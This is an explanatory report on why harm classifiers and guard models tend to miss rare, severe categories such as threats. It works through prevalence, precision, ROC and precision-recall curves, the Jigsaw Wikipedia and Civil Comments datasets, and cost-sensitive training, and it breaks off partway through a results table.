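# Why harm classifiers often miss the rarest and most severe categories

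## How harm detection works and how it is scored

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a text contains harmful content, such as an insult, a threat or instructions for building a weapon. Social networks and news sites run classifiers on users' posts. AI companies run them on chatbot conversations, often using a guard model, which classifies a prompt or an AI's reply as harmful or not. People can read only a tiny part of this material, so the classifier's output largely determines which part they read.

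People often complain that harm classifiers do well on common, fairly mild kinds of harm and badly on the rare, severe kinds, where a miss does the most damage. This is hard to check because several of the usual measures of quality change with how common a category is, even when the classifier's ability stays the same.

### From text to flag

Developers start with a taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free classifier for software developers, lists thirteen, including harassment and threatening harassment, which adds violence or serious harm towards the target. For each category, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs there. A score above a set threshold flags the content as harmful. In the guide's worked example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and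 0.38 for graphic violence, and is flagged only for violence.

Lowering a threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless material. Developers can ignore the ready-made flags and set their own thresholds on the scores, though OpenAI warns that these may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model. Guard models built on large language models usually don't give developers this choice, because they answer with a verdict in words and the threshold is fixed. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in a local language setting, still gets a score from them by estimating a probability behind each verdict, then varies the threshold on that score.

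### Rarity and severity

Severity is how much damage one undetected instance can do. Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to a category, and in principle it can be measured by counting. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company samples views of content on Facebook and Instagram, has people label them, and estimates the share of views that showed a violation. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%.

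Severity has no comparable measure. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 people in eight countries how large a fine the poster of harmful content should pay and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. In every country, the answers grew exponentially from the mildest to the worst of 66 types of content. American respondents rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, the ratio was only 1.88, so a short rating scale can badly understate the severity of the worst content. Countries sometimes ranked the same type very differently, and the sexualisation of minors moved by 45 places out of 66. These results measure perception and are weak evidence of actual damage, but they do support the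 idea that one miss in the worst category can outweigh many in the mildest.

The most severe harms are often also the rarest, partly because few people commit them. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that far more footage exists of nudity than of gun violence, and that designated terrorist organisations have left little public material to train on. Taxonomies add to the effect because a severe category is often a subset of a milder one, as threatening harassment is of harassment, and so cannot contain more examples. Severity also varies within a category. *BingoGuard* (2025), for example, grades harmful replies about invading someone's privacy from level 1, for discussion only, to level 4, for instructions that a person could act on.

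But rarity and severity do not always go together. Violent content is more prevalent than nudity on Facebook, yet Jiang and colleagues' American respondents ranked violence as worse than sexual content (median ranks of 23 and 32, where 1 is worst). Abuse aimed at chess players, an example in OpenAI's own definitions, is presumably rare but not especially severe. An ordinary classifier has no information about severity unless somebody builds it into the training or the threshold. So if it performs worse on severe categories, the cause must be something that correlates with severity, and rarity is only one candidate.

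### One table of counts

Take an invented test of 10,000 messages, of which 100 are threats. At some threshold the classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

If a classifier checks 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, it might flag 80 of the harmful items and 99 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 of 179, or about 45%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.57 here and lies closer to the lower of the two. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and it counts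 a missed bomb threat the same as a missed insult.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all items it gets right, is 98.8%. A program that never flags anything would score 99% while missing every harmful item. Shenkman and colleagues make the same point about terrorist propaganda, where a program that labels everything innocent would be right at least 99.9% of the time.

Each category has its own table of this kind, and an overall score has to combine them. A micro average pools all the items, so common categories dominate the score, while a macro average gives each category equal weight.

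Precision is also easier for an operator to check than recall. Measuring precision only requires reviewing the 179 flagged messages. Measuring recall requires searching the other 9,821 for the 20 missed threats, and on a real platform there are billions to search. Meta's public figures reflect this difference. They put enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and for misses they give prevalence, which measures the violations that people still saw. Prevalence can be low because detection is good or because there was little of the harm to begin with.

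### What prevalence does to precision

Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share πr of all items is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is a threat, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 10 million messages, 1,000 are threats, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless messages. Precision is 900 / 10,899, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. Yet email providers would accept this false positive rate in a spam filter, since they tolerate up to roughly 0.1%, according to Shenkman and colleagues.

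Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 47%. An operator who wants fewer wasted reviews will therefore try to reduce false positives. The quickest way to do that is to raise the threshold, which also lowers recall.

The same classifier would have a precision of 90% on a category that makes up 1% of messages, and 99% on one that makes up 8%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour by language models, reports precision at 8% prevalence. The 8% figure comes from estimates of how many real queries are malicious, and is described in a footnote as a proxy. It also covers malicious queries of all kinds, and any single grave category will be a small part of that.

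Dividing precision by its complement gives a tidier form of the formula:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

When two classifiers are run on the same stream of messages, π is the same for both, so the one with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for made-up references in papers, shows this in practice. The order of the tools stayed essentially the same when the share of made-up references varied between 1% and 5%. But at a prevalence of 2%, the best independent tool had a precision of only about 16%. The tools that flagged most readily caught at least 87% of the made-up references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags were correct.

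### Scores that cover every threshold

Each threshold produces its own table of counts. Plotting recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, because a random selection of items contains harmful ones in the same proportion as the whole set. That baseline is 0.09 when there is one harmful item for every ten harmless ones (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*).

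AUPRC values for categories of different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Self-harm has 0.841, and instructions for self-harm 0.673. All seven subcategories score below their parent categories. This may be partly because the classifier is worse at the graver material. But each subcategory is narrower than its parent, so it probably also has fewer examples in the test data, and the document gives no counts that would allow a correction. The effect of prevalence can be large. At a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier from the table above has a precision of 90% when the category makes up a tenth of the test data, and 62% when it makes up a fiftieth.

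Researchers disagree about which of the two areas suits rare categories better. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall curve. In their small example, recall stays at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4 while the harmful share drops from a half to a quarter. Precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, but the ROC plot does not change. A related weakness, more important for harm detection, is that the ROC AUC counts the whole range of false positive rates, most of which no operator would accept. A classifier that catches 20% of threats at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and all of them at 5%, can have a ROC AUC of 0.98 and still be nearly useless at the low false positive rates an operator would accept.

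McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the advice to prefer AUPRC when one class is much rarer than the other. They prove that correcting a ranking mistake, where a harmless item sits just above a harmful one, raises the ROC AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC most near the top. Missed threats typically rank lower. Where misses are especially harmful, they argue, a measure should favour corrections at low scores, however rare the positive class is. They also simulated a population with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Selecting models by AUPRC favoured the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the second group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer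 where they did not. None of these datasets concerned harmful text, but topics of conversation plausibly behave like such groups, and a developer who picks a guard model by one pooled AUPRC could end up improving it mainly on topics where harm is common.

Recall and the false positive rate, measured at the threshold in use, are the safest figures for comparing a rare category with a common one because neither depends on prevalence. Both still need enough examples to be reliable.

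### How little a few examples establish

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. This limit comes from setting the probability of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the error rate p. A classifier that makes no errors in 1,500 trials could still have an error rate of 0.2%.

Test sets for grave categories are often too small to measure recall precisely. A classifier that catches 21 threats out of 21 has a measured recall of 100%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit on its true recall is 0.05 to the power 1/21, or about 87%. With one miss among the 21, the limit would fall to about 79%. To support a claim of 99% recall, the classifier would need to catch 299 threats in a row. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read roughly 3 million randomly chosen messages to find that many. The false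 positive rate is much easier to estimate, because harmless messages are easy to find and 3,000 of them without a false alarm are enough to put the rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level.

The same shortage of examples affects areas under curves. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of threshold-free measures, notes that the measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and strongly imbalanced. Even Meta often finds too few examples of very rarely viewed violations in its samples to estimate their prevalence, so it publishes only an upper limit. Meta gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, which is what a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give.

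All these limits assume that the test examples are a random sample of the harm that occurs. If the developers wrote the examples themselves, the true uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size.

### The hypothesis and four possible causes

This report tests whether harm classifiers have lower recall on rare and severe categories than on common and mild ones at a similar false positive rate. Good detection in a rare, severe category counts against this claim, as does poor detection in a common, mild one. Four causes could produce the pattern, and the evidence for each is different.

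1. The classifier saw too few training examples. In that case more examples of the category should raise recall, and rare but mild categories should suffer just as much as rare and grave ones.
2. The scores hide the failure. A pooled average or an accuracy of 99% can look fine while one category fails, so nobody repairs it. Recall for each category, with the number of examples behind it, would expose this.
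3. The category is hard to define or to recognise. A threat may depend on who is speaking to whom, and a question about a pathogen may come from a student. Human labellers should then disagree as well, and extra examples should help less.
4. Operators keep the threshold high to limit false alarms. The classifier would then rank harmful items well above harmless ones and still leave many of them unflagged, and a lower threshold would recover them at a price in false alarms, which makes the choice one about costs. There is some direct evidence of this trade. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that violent and graphic posts grew from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to roughly 0.09%. The company attributes this partly to people sharing more of such material and partly to its own efforts to make fewer enforcement mistakes.

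## Threats among Wikipedia comments

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on talk pages, and some of these discussions turn abusive. In December 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, published a large set of talk-page comments for a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle. Human raters had labelled the comments for abuse. Jigsaw and Google already ran a toxicity classifier for websites, but its users could not choose which kinds of toxicity to look for. A site that tolerates swearing may still want to know about threats, so entrants had to score every comment separately for six harm categories.

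The full set has 223,549 comments, and raters gave no harm label to 201,081 of them. The other 22,468 carry 49,596 labels, because a comment can have more than one, such as obscene and insult. The counts below come from *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Category | Comments | Prevalence | Accuracy if nothing is ever flagged | Precision at 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
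|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% | 90.4% | 90% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 84% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 83% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 46% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 44% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 22% |

Jigsaw described a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It never published official definitions of the six categories, so researchers who need them write their own. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which has language models judge these comments, describes a threat as language that expresses an intent to harm, intimidate or cause fear, and severe toxicity as highly aggressive or deeply offensive language. By these definitions, severe toxicity is a more intense form of ordinary toxicity, while a threat is a different kind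 of act. Nobody graded the 689 threats by severity, and some are presumably idle.

According to a participant's account, *Kaggle* (2018), part of the contest's data turned out to have been public already, so Jigsaw had to label a new test set and the contest ran a month longer. The new comments differed slightly from the training data. The organisers also replaced the original measure, log loss, which depends on the exact probabilities a classifier gives, with the mean ROC AUC over the six categories, which depends only on the order of those probabilities. The participant welcomed this change because teams had been raising their scores by rescaling their outputs. The final training set has 159,571 comments, including 478 threats, and the final test set has 63,978 comments, including 211 threats.

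### What 478 examples teach a classifier

Most classifiers of this kind learn by gradient descent. The training program compares the classifier's estimate for each comment with the rater's label, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. With log loss, the adjustment to a comment's raw score is proportional to y − p, where p is the estimated probability of a threat and y is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise.

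Suppose an untrained classifier gives every comment a probability of 0.5. Each of the 478 threats then pushes the scores up by 0.5, and each of the 159,093 other comments pushes them down by 0.5. The downward push is 333 times as strong. Mohammad (2025), in *CoGate-LSTM*, calls this gradient dilution and writes the average push as

$$\frac{N_{\text{threat}}}{N}\,\bar g_{\text{threat}} + \frac{N_{\text{other}}}{N}\,\bar g_{\text{other}}$$

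where each ḡ is the average push from one group and the fractions are the groups' shares of the data. Training programs also work through the data in small batches. If they draw the comments at random, about 83% of batches of 64 contain no threat at all.

The dilution weakens as scores fall. The two pushes balance when the average estimate reaches 0.3%, the true prevalence. At that score, a threat pushes with a strength of 0.997 and a harmless comment with a strength of 0.003, so the two groups push about equally hard in total. From then on, the classifier can improve only by finding features that separate them. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the same sequence, in which models fit the majority first and learn the minority's features later. Researchers have known of the problem since the 1990s, and one common response is to give rare examples more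 weight in the loss.

That second phase depends on the 478 threats, which cover only a small part of the ways people threaten each other. A classifier can learn from them that "kill" near "you" is a bad sign, but it may never have seen a threat that consists only of the target's home address. The same problem affects even the toxic category, which has about 32 times as many training comments as the threat category. Van Aken's team read 200 toxic comments that their best system had missed. Half contained no common swear word or hateful word, and 30% contained rare or unknown words.

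Because threats are rare, "no" is also the right answer for nearly every comment. If a phrase is 100 times as common in threats as in other comments, the odds that a comment containing it is a threat are still only 100 to 333, a probability of 23%. A classifier that estimates this probability accurately would not flag the comment at the usual threshold of 0.5. It would flag the comment only if the phrase were more than 333 times as common in threats.

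Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, ran experiments on the threat category that help separate these effects. They cut the training set to a twentieth of its size, which left 25 threats among 7,980 comments and kept the prevalence at 0.3%. They then raised the number of threats to 500, either by copying the 25 or by adding 475 new ones written by the language model GPT-2. They trained four classifiers on each version: two logistic regressions, which add up weights for sequences of characters or words; a convolutional network; and BERT, a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia and books. The table gives their recall on the 211 test threats, at a threshold of 0.5.

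| Threats in training | Logistic regression, characters | Logistic regression, words | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 478 real | 34% | 36% | 33% | 54% |
| 25 real | 3% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 25 real, copied to make 500 | 16% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 25 real and 475 by GPT-2 | 33% | 42% | 46% | 62% |

With 25 threats, recall collapsed for every classifier, although the imbalance was the same as before. The absolute number of examples therefore matters, and a rare category in a huge dataset may be easier to detect than a common one in a small dataset. Copying threats gives them more weight in training but adds no new wording. It helped BERT greatly, plausibly because BERT had already learned related phrasings in pre-training. It did not help the two classifiers that work with whole words, which needed the new vocabulary in text generated by GPT-2.

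However, part of the improvement comes only from the classifiers flagging comments more readily. BERT's precision was 15% when trained with GPT-2's threats and 54% when trained with the full set of real ones, which correspond to false positive rates of about 1.2% and 0.15%. The effect is even clearer in the character-based logistic regression. After training on 25 threats, it had a ROC AUC of 0.973 but flagged only 3% of threats. Adding GPT-2's examples raised its recall to 33% and left its ROC AUC almost unchanged at 0.969, so a lower threshold would probably have achieved much the same without any new data. A lower threshold would not have done the same for BERT, whose ROC AUC rose from 0.816 to 0.964.

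### How the scores hide the misses

Accuracy hides all of this, since a classifier that never flags a threat is right about 99.7% of the Wikipedia comments.

For *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett, Jones and colleagues built a classifier called Celadon to find discrimination and violence in old books and newspapers before anyone trains a language model on them. Celadon scores a text from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. About 98% of the training texts score 0 for discrimination based on disability, and 64% score 0 for violence. Celadon's test accuracy was 98.5% for disability and 79.9% for violence, but Arnett and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading, because the classifier does well on the rare category by predicting 0 most often. When they weighted accuracy to allow for the uneven distribution of scores, it was lower for disability (69.7%) than for violence (74.5%).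 If the weighting treats the four scores equally, a classifier that always predicted 0 would get only 25%, so Celadon must have learned something about the rare scores.

Averages over categories can hide a failure in the same way. A classifier that recognised the other five kinds of Wikipedia abuse perfectly but missed all 689 threats would still have a micro-averaged recall of 98.6%, because threats are only 1.4% of the 49,596 harm labels. Its macro-averaged recall, which weights all six categories equally, would be 83.3%. Van Aken and colleagues chose a macro-averaged F1 because it is more informative when categories differ so much in size.

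The contest's mean ROC AUC is also a macro average. This was a good choice, because an entry that was perfect on five categories and guessed on threats would have scored 0.917, far below the winner's 0.9885. But the winning score still allows large differences between categories, since five perfect scores and 0.931 on threats would produce the same mean.

A classifier can have a higher ROC AUC than the winner's and still raise many false alarms. If the scores of threats and of other comments followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a ROC AUC of about 0.995. On all 223,549 comments, it would flag 620 threats and 2,229 comments that contain no threat.

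The word "macro" can also mislead. Juuti and colleagues' macro F1 for a single category is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding threats and one for finding non-threats. The second is always close to 1 because non-threats are so common. After training on 25 threats, BERT flagged no threats in any of 30 repetitions, so its F1 on threats was zero, but its macro F1 was 0.50.

Researchers still use the dataset, sometimes in samples too small to measure recall on threats. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tests on 1,500 comments from it, which would contain four or five threats at a prevalence of 0.3%.

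### How many threats classifiers found

Van Aken and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the contest data and set a separate threshold for each category to maximise F1. In their published comparisons, single models had an F1 of 0.67 to 0.74 on threats, compared with averages of 0.75 to 0.78 across all categories. The best of these models on threats was a logistic regression on character sequences, the simplest type of model in the study.

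Van Aken's classifiers probably did worse on threats than their scores and the modest gap suggest. Juuti and colleagues report F1 scores on threats of 0.69 to 0.72 for similar models and describe them as comparable with van Aken's. If van Aken's scores, like these, average the F1 for threats with the F1 for non-threats, then F1 on threats alone was only about 0.34 to 0.48.

Van Aken and colleagues report that combining models helped most on the sparse categories. Their evidence is that different models' predictions differed more on threats than on other abuse. For example, the outputs of a convolutional network and a recurrent network had a correlation of 0.65 on threats and 0.85 on average. Combining models can correct errors when the models make different mistakes, even if their F1 scores are equal. Each model had probably learned a different part of the small vocabulary available. But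 the ensemble reached an average F1 of 0.791, against 0.783 for the best single model, and the study gives no separate F1 for the ensemble on threats.

When trained with all 478 threats in the training set, Juuti and colleagues' classifiers caught between 33% and 54% of the test threats. BERT, the best of them, missed about 97 of 211. These are poor results for a category most people would consider grave. However, the classifiers rarely flagged non-threatening comments, as their precision implies false positive rates between 0.07% and 0.16%.

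Recall can be just as poor for a common category as for threats when the false positive rate is very low. Mohammad tested XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on separating toxic comments from harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 81 of about 28,700 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 0.28%, and caught 47% of the toxic ones. A logistic regression in the same test caught 87%, at a false positive rate of 5.6%. The two studies used different models and different splits of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent weakness on threats comes from where the threshold lies. The operator of a toxicity filter can lower the threshold because toxic comments are common enough to keep precision acceptable. Threats are so rare that, at a false positive rate of 5.6%, even perfect recall would give a precision of about 5%.

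More examples did not always help either. Juuti and colleagues repeated their tests on identity hate, which has 1,405 training examples, almost three times as many as threats. BERT and the character-based logistic regression both had higher recall on identity hate than on threats (62% against 54% for BERT). The convolutional network caught 20% of identity hate, against 33% of threats, and the word-based logistic regression also did worse.

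The gap is much wider in results on YouTube, probably because of the unusual mix of comments in the sample. Alshamrani, Abusnaina and colleagues (2021), in *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults*, trained classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, adjusted them with half of a set of 5,958 labelled comments on children's videos, and tested them on the other half. They report an F1 of 86.6% for toxic comments and 52.9% for threats. In their sample, 69% of the comments were toxic and about 9% were threats. If the test half had the same mix, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 82% for toxic comments and 17% for threats. The classifiers would then have beaten that program by about 5 percentage points for toxic comments and 36 for threats.

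In the YouTube test, recall was 93.5% for toxic comments, 71.3% for threats and 66.7% for insults. The gap between toxic comments and threats fits the idea that classifiers miss more of the rare, severe category, but recall was lowest for insults, even though the Wikipedia training data contains 16 times as many insults as threats. Alshamrani and colleagues attribute the low recall on threats and identity hate to the small number of samples and to ambiguous language. The result for insults suggests that the cause is ambiguity, or at least something other than a shortage of examples. One person labeled all the YouTube comments, so someone else might have defined insults differently.

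Doubtful labels are a problem in the Wikipedia data as well. Van Aken and colleagues disagreed with the raters on 23% of the toxic comments their ensemble missed, and on 53% of its supposed false alarms. They did not check the threat labels in this way. With only 211 threats in the test set, a few dozen wrong labels would noticeably change the measured recall.

### Why severe toxicity behaves differently

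Rarity does not seem to be the main obstacle to detecting threats, because severe toxicity is also rare but was much easier to detect, even with few labels. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on numerical features from inside two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. With 10% of the labels, threats had the lowest ROC AUC of the six categories, at about 76% for both models. Severe toxicity had the highest, at 91% with Llama 2 and 89% with Mistral. Ordinary toxic comments, which are about eleven times as common as severely toxic ones, were at 87% and 88%.

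The number of examples cannot explain this, because severe toxicity was easier to learn than threats even from fewer examples. In this experiment, 10% of the labels contained roughly 33 threats, while 2% contained only about 20 examples of severe toxicity. Yet with that 2%, the ROC AUC for severe toxicity with Llama 2 was already 82%.

With the whole training set and a stronger classifier, threats still had the lowest score, 99.3%, while every other category scored at or near 100%. Scores this close to perfect are hard to reconcile with the doubtful labels that van Aken and colleagues found, so the results from the smaller sets of labels are better evidence.

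Shared vocabulary is a likely reason for the difference. Severely toxic comments probably contain many swear words, the cue that toxicity classifiers learn most readily. Van Aken and colleagues found swear words in 60% of the false alarms they examined. A comment is a threat if it states an intention to hurt someone, which it can do without swearing. However, the experiments don't test this explanation directly, and most threats are abusive in other ways too. Juuti and colleagues counted 449 of the 478 training threats that also carry the toxic label.

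The high ROC AUC also overstates how well classifiers recognise severity. About 91% of the comments that are not severely toxic carry no harm label. A classifier that ranked every severely toxic comment above these, but could not tell severe toxicity from other abuse and ordered all the abusive comments at random, would have a ROC AUC of 0.95 for severe toxicity. This is higher than the 0.91 that Balestriero and colleagues measured.

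F1 makes classifiers look worse, because it falls when they confuse severe toxicity with ordinary toxicity, which is much more common. Mohammad reports that BERT had an F1 of 0.42 on severe toxicity, 0.51 on threats and 0.81 on obscenity. These numbers may be unreliable, because the preprint also gives BERT a macro-averaged F1 of 0.81, while its six category scores average 0.64. If the category scores are roughly right, BERT was worse at singling out severe toxicity than threats, even though severe toxicity has almost three times as many examples.

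Whether this matters depends on what the site does with flagged comments. If moderators delete anything abusive, they don't need to distinguish toxic from severely toxic comments, and they will remove many threats even when the classifier fails to label them as threats. If they want to warn the target or call the police, they need the threat label, or someone has to find 689 threats among more than 21,000 toxic comments. The toxic label also doesn't cover every threat. Juuti and colleagues read the 29 threats in the training data that raters had not labelled toxic and found that all of them were genuine.

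## Reweighted training on comments from news sites

Civil Comments hosted comment sections for independent English-language news sites. It closed in 2017 and released its archive of about two million comments for research. The usual training set contains 1.8 million of them. Jigsaw showed each comment to about ten raters, and some to more than a hundred. Researchers usually count a comment as toxic, or as a threat, if more than half of its raters chose that label. The archive has almost seven times as many threats as the Wikipedia data, which makes it good for testing cost-sensitive learning. This method gives more weight to some errors than others, either during training or when choosing the threshold.

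The counts below come from *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Category | Comments | Prevalence | Comments without the label for each one with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic | 159,782 | 8.0% | 12 |
| Insult | 118,079 | 5.9% | 16 |
| Identity attack | 14,761 | 0.7% | 134 |
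| Obscene | 10,671 | 0.5% | 186 |
| Sexually explicit | 5,127 | 0.3% | 389 |
| Threat | 4,725 | 0.2% | 422 |
| Severe toxic | 13 | 0.0007% | 153,808 |

Only 13 comments count as severely toxic, compared with 1,962 in the much smaller Wikipedia set. The majority rule is probably part of the reason, since raters who agree that a comment is toxic may still disagree about whether it is severe. Duchêne's team dropped the category because of its rarity, so their benchmark has no score for the label meant to capture severity.

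### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a classifier estimates that a comment has probability p of being a threat. If a moderator's time on a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed threat costs c_FN, then flagging the comment has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, compares the two and derives the rule to flag when

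$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to estimate how bad either error is on its own.

This is far below the usual threshold of 50%. In the Wikipedia data, a phrase would have to be only about 7 times as common in threats as in other comments to justify a flag, instead of 333 times.

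The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the comments with a score of 2% really are threats. If only 0.5% of them are, the operator is in effect treating a miss as 200 times as bad as a false alarm without meaning to.

Calibration is hard to check for a rare category. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 comments that scored about 2% and find 20 threats. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so an operator who wanted a cost ratio of 50 could be using anything from 31 to 81. Narrowing the interval to within 10% of the estimate would take roughly 380 threats, and so about 19,000 comments scored near 2%, but the whole Wikipedia test set has only 211 threats. Measures that average calibration over all comments don't help much, because nearly all comments score close to zero. A classifier that gave every news comment a 0.24% chance of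 being a threat would be perfectly calibrated but would never flag anything at a threshold of 2%.

Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks items well but gives probabilities that are too extreme. An operator can try many thresholds on labelled comments and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This avoids the need for calibration, but the result still depends on how many threats the labelled comments contain.

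### Putting the costs into training

Developers can also leave the threshold at 50% and change the training instead. The simplest method is to multiply the loss on each threat by a weight w:

$$L = -\,w\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here y is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise. If the true probability of a threat is η, the score that minimises this loss is wη/(wη + 1 − η), which reaches 50% when η is 1/(1 + w). A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to about 2%, at least for a classifier flexible enough to reach the minimum.

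A common weight is the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones, as in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026). The last column of the table gives these weights for the news comments. They measure rarity, so they match severity only by chance. A threat would get a weight of 422 and a sexually explicit comment 389, although few people would consider them almost equally severe. For severe toxicity the weight would be about 154,000, so 13 comments would count for as much as all the others together. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), on detecting attacks against AI services, describes the same instability for a class 10,000 times rarer than normal traffic. Its remedy is to raise the frequency ratio to a power, which can be set below 1 to shrink the largest weights.

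Oversampling copies the rare examples, and undersampling deletes common ones. Both change the balance of the loss in much the same way as weights. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*) makes a classifier with a threshold of 50% act as if its threshold were p*. For a threshold of 2%, this means keeping about one harmless comment in 50. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then setting the threshold, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees studied.

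Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right:

$$L=-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

In this formula, p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and γ is a number the developer chooses, often 2. Setting γ to 2 cuts the loss on a harmless comment to a ten-thousandth if the classifier is 99% sure it is harmless, while a threat with a score of 10% keeps 81% of its loss. The hundreds of thousands of easy comments then have much less total influence on training.

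But focal loss doesn't penalize misses more than false alarms. Its formula treats the two labels alike, so a score of 50% still corresponds to a true probability of 50%. Developers who want unequal penalties have to add a class weight, usually written α. Focal loss also distorts scores between 50% and either extreme. With γ = 2, the expected loss for a comment with a 2% chance of being a threat is lowest at a score of about 19%. An operator who applied Elkan's 2% threshold directly to these scores would flag comments with a true probability as low as about 0.002%.

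Logit adjustment corrects for the training frequencies explicitly. A classifier that chooses between classes gives each class y a raw score, or logit, f_y(x), and the adjusted score is

$$f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y$$

where π_y is the share of the training data in class y and τ sets the strength of the correction. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the version with τ = 1 from Bayes' rule, since dividing a probability by the class's frequency leaves only the evidence from the example itself. For threats in the news comments, this adds log 422, or about 6.0, to the log-odds. It has the same effect as lowering the threshold to the prevalence, 0.24%. An operator who prefers the 50-to-1 cost ratio would add log 50, or 3.9. As *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out, the correction is only right if the original probabilities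 are calibrated, so it has the same weakness as Elkan's rule.

### What the losses did to sixteen classifiers

Duchêne and colleagues trained 16 classifiers on six categories, with three passes through the training data. Ten were BERT-type language models or close relatives, and the rest were recurrent networks, convolutional networks and a small transformer originally designed for images. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with four loss functions. The table gives the test-set results at a threshold of 0.5.

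| Loss for RoBERTa | Mean ROC AUC | Recall | Precision | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log loss | 0.9813 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.536 | 0.475 |
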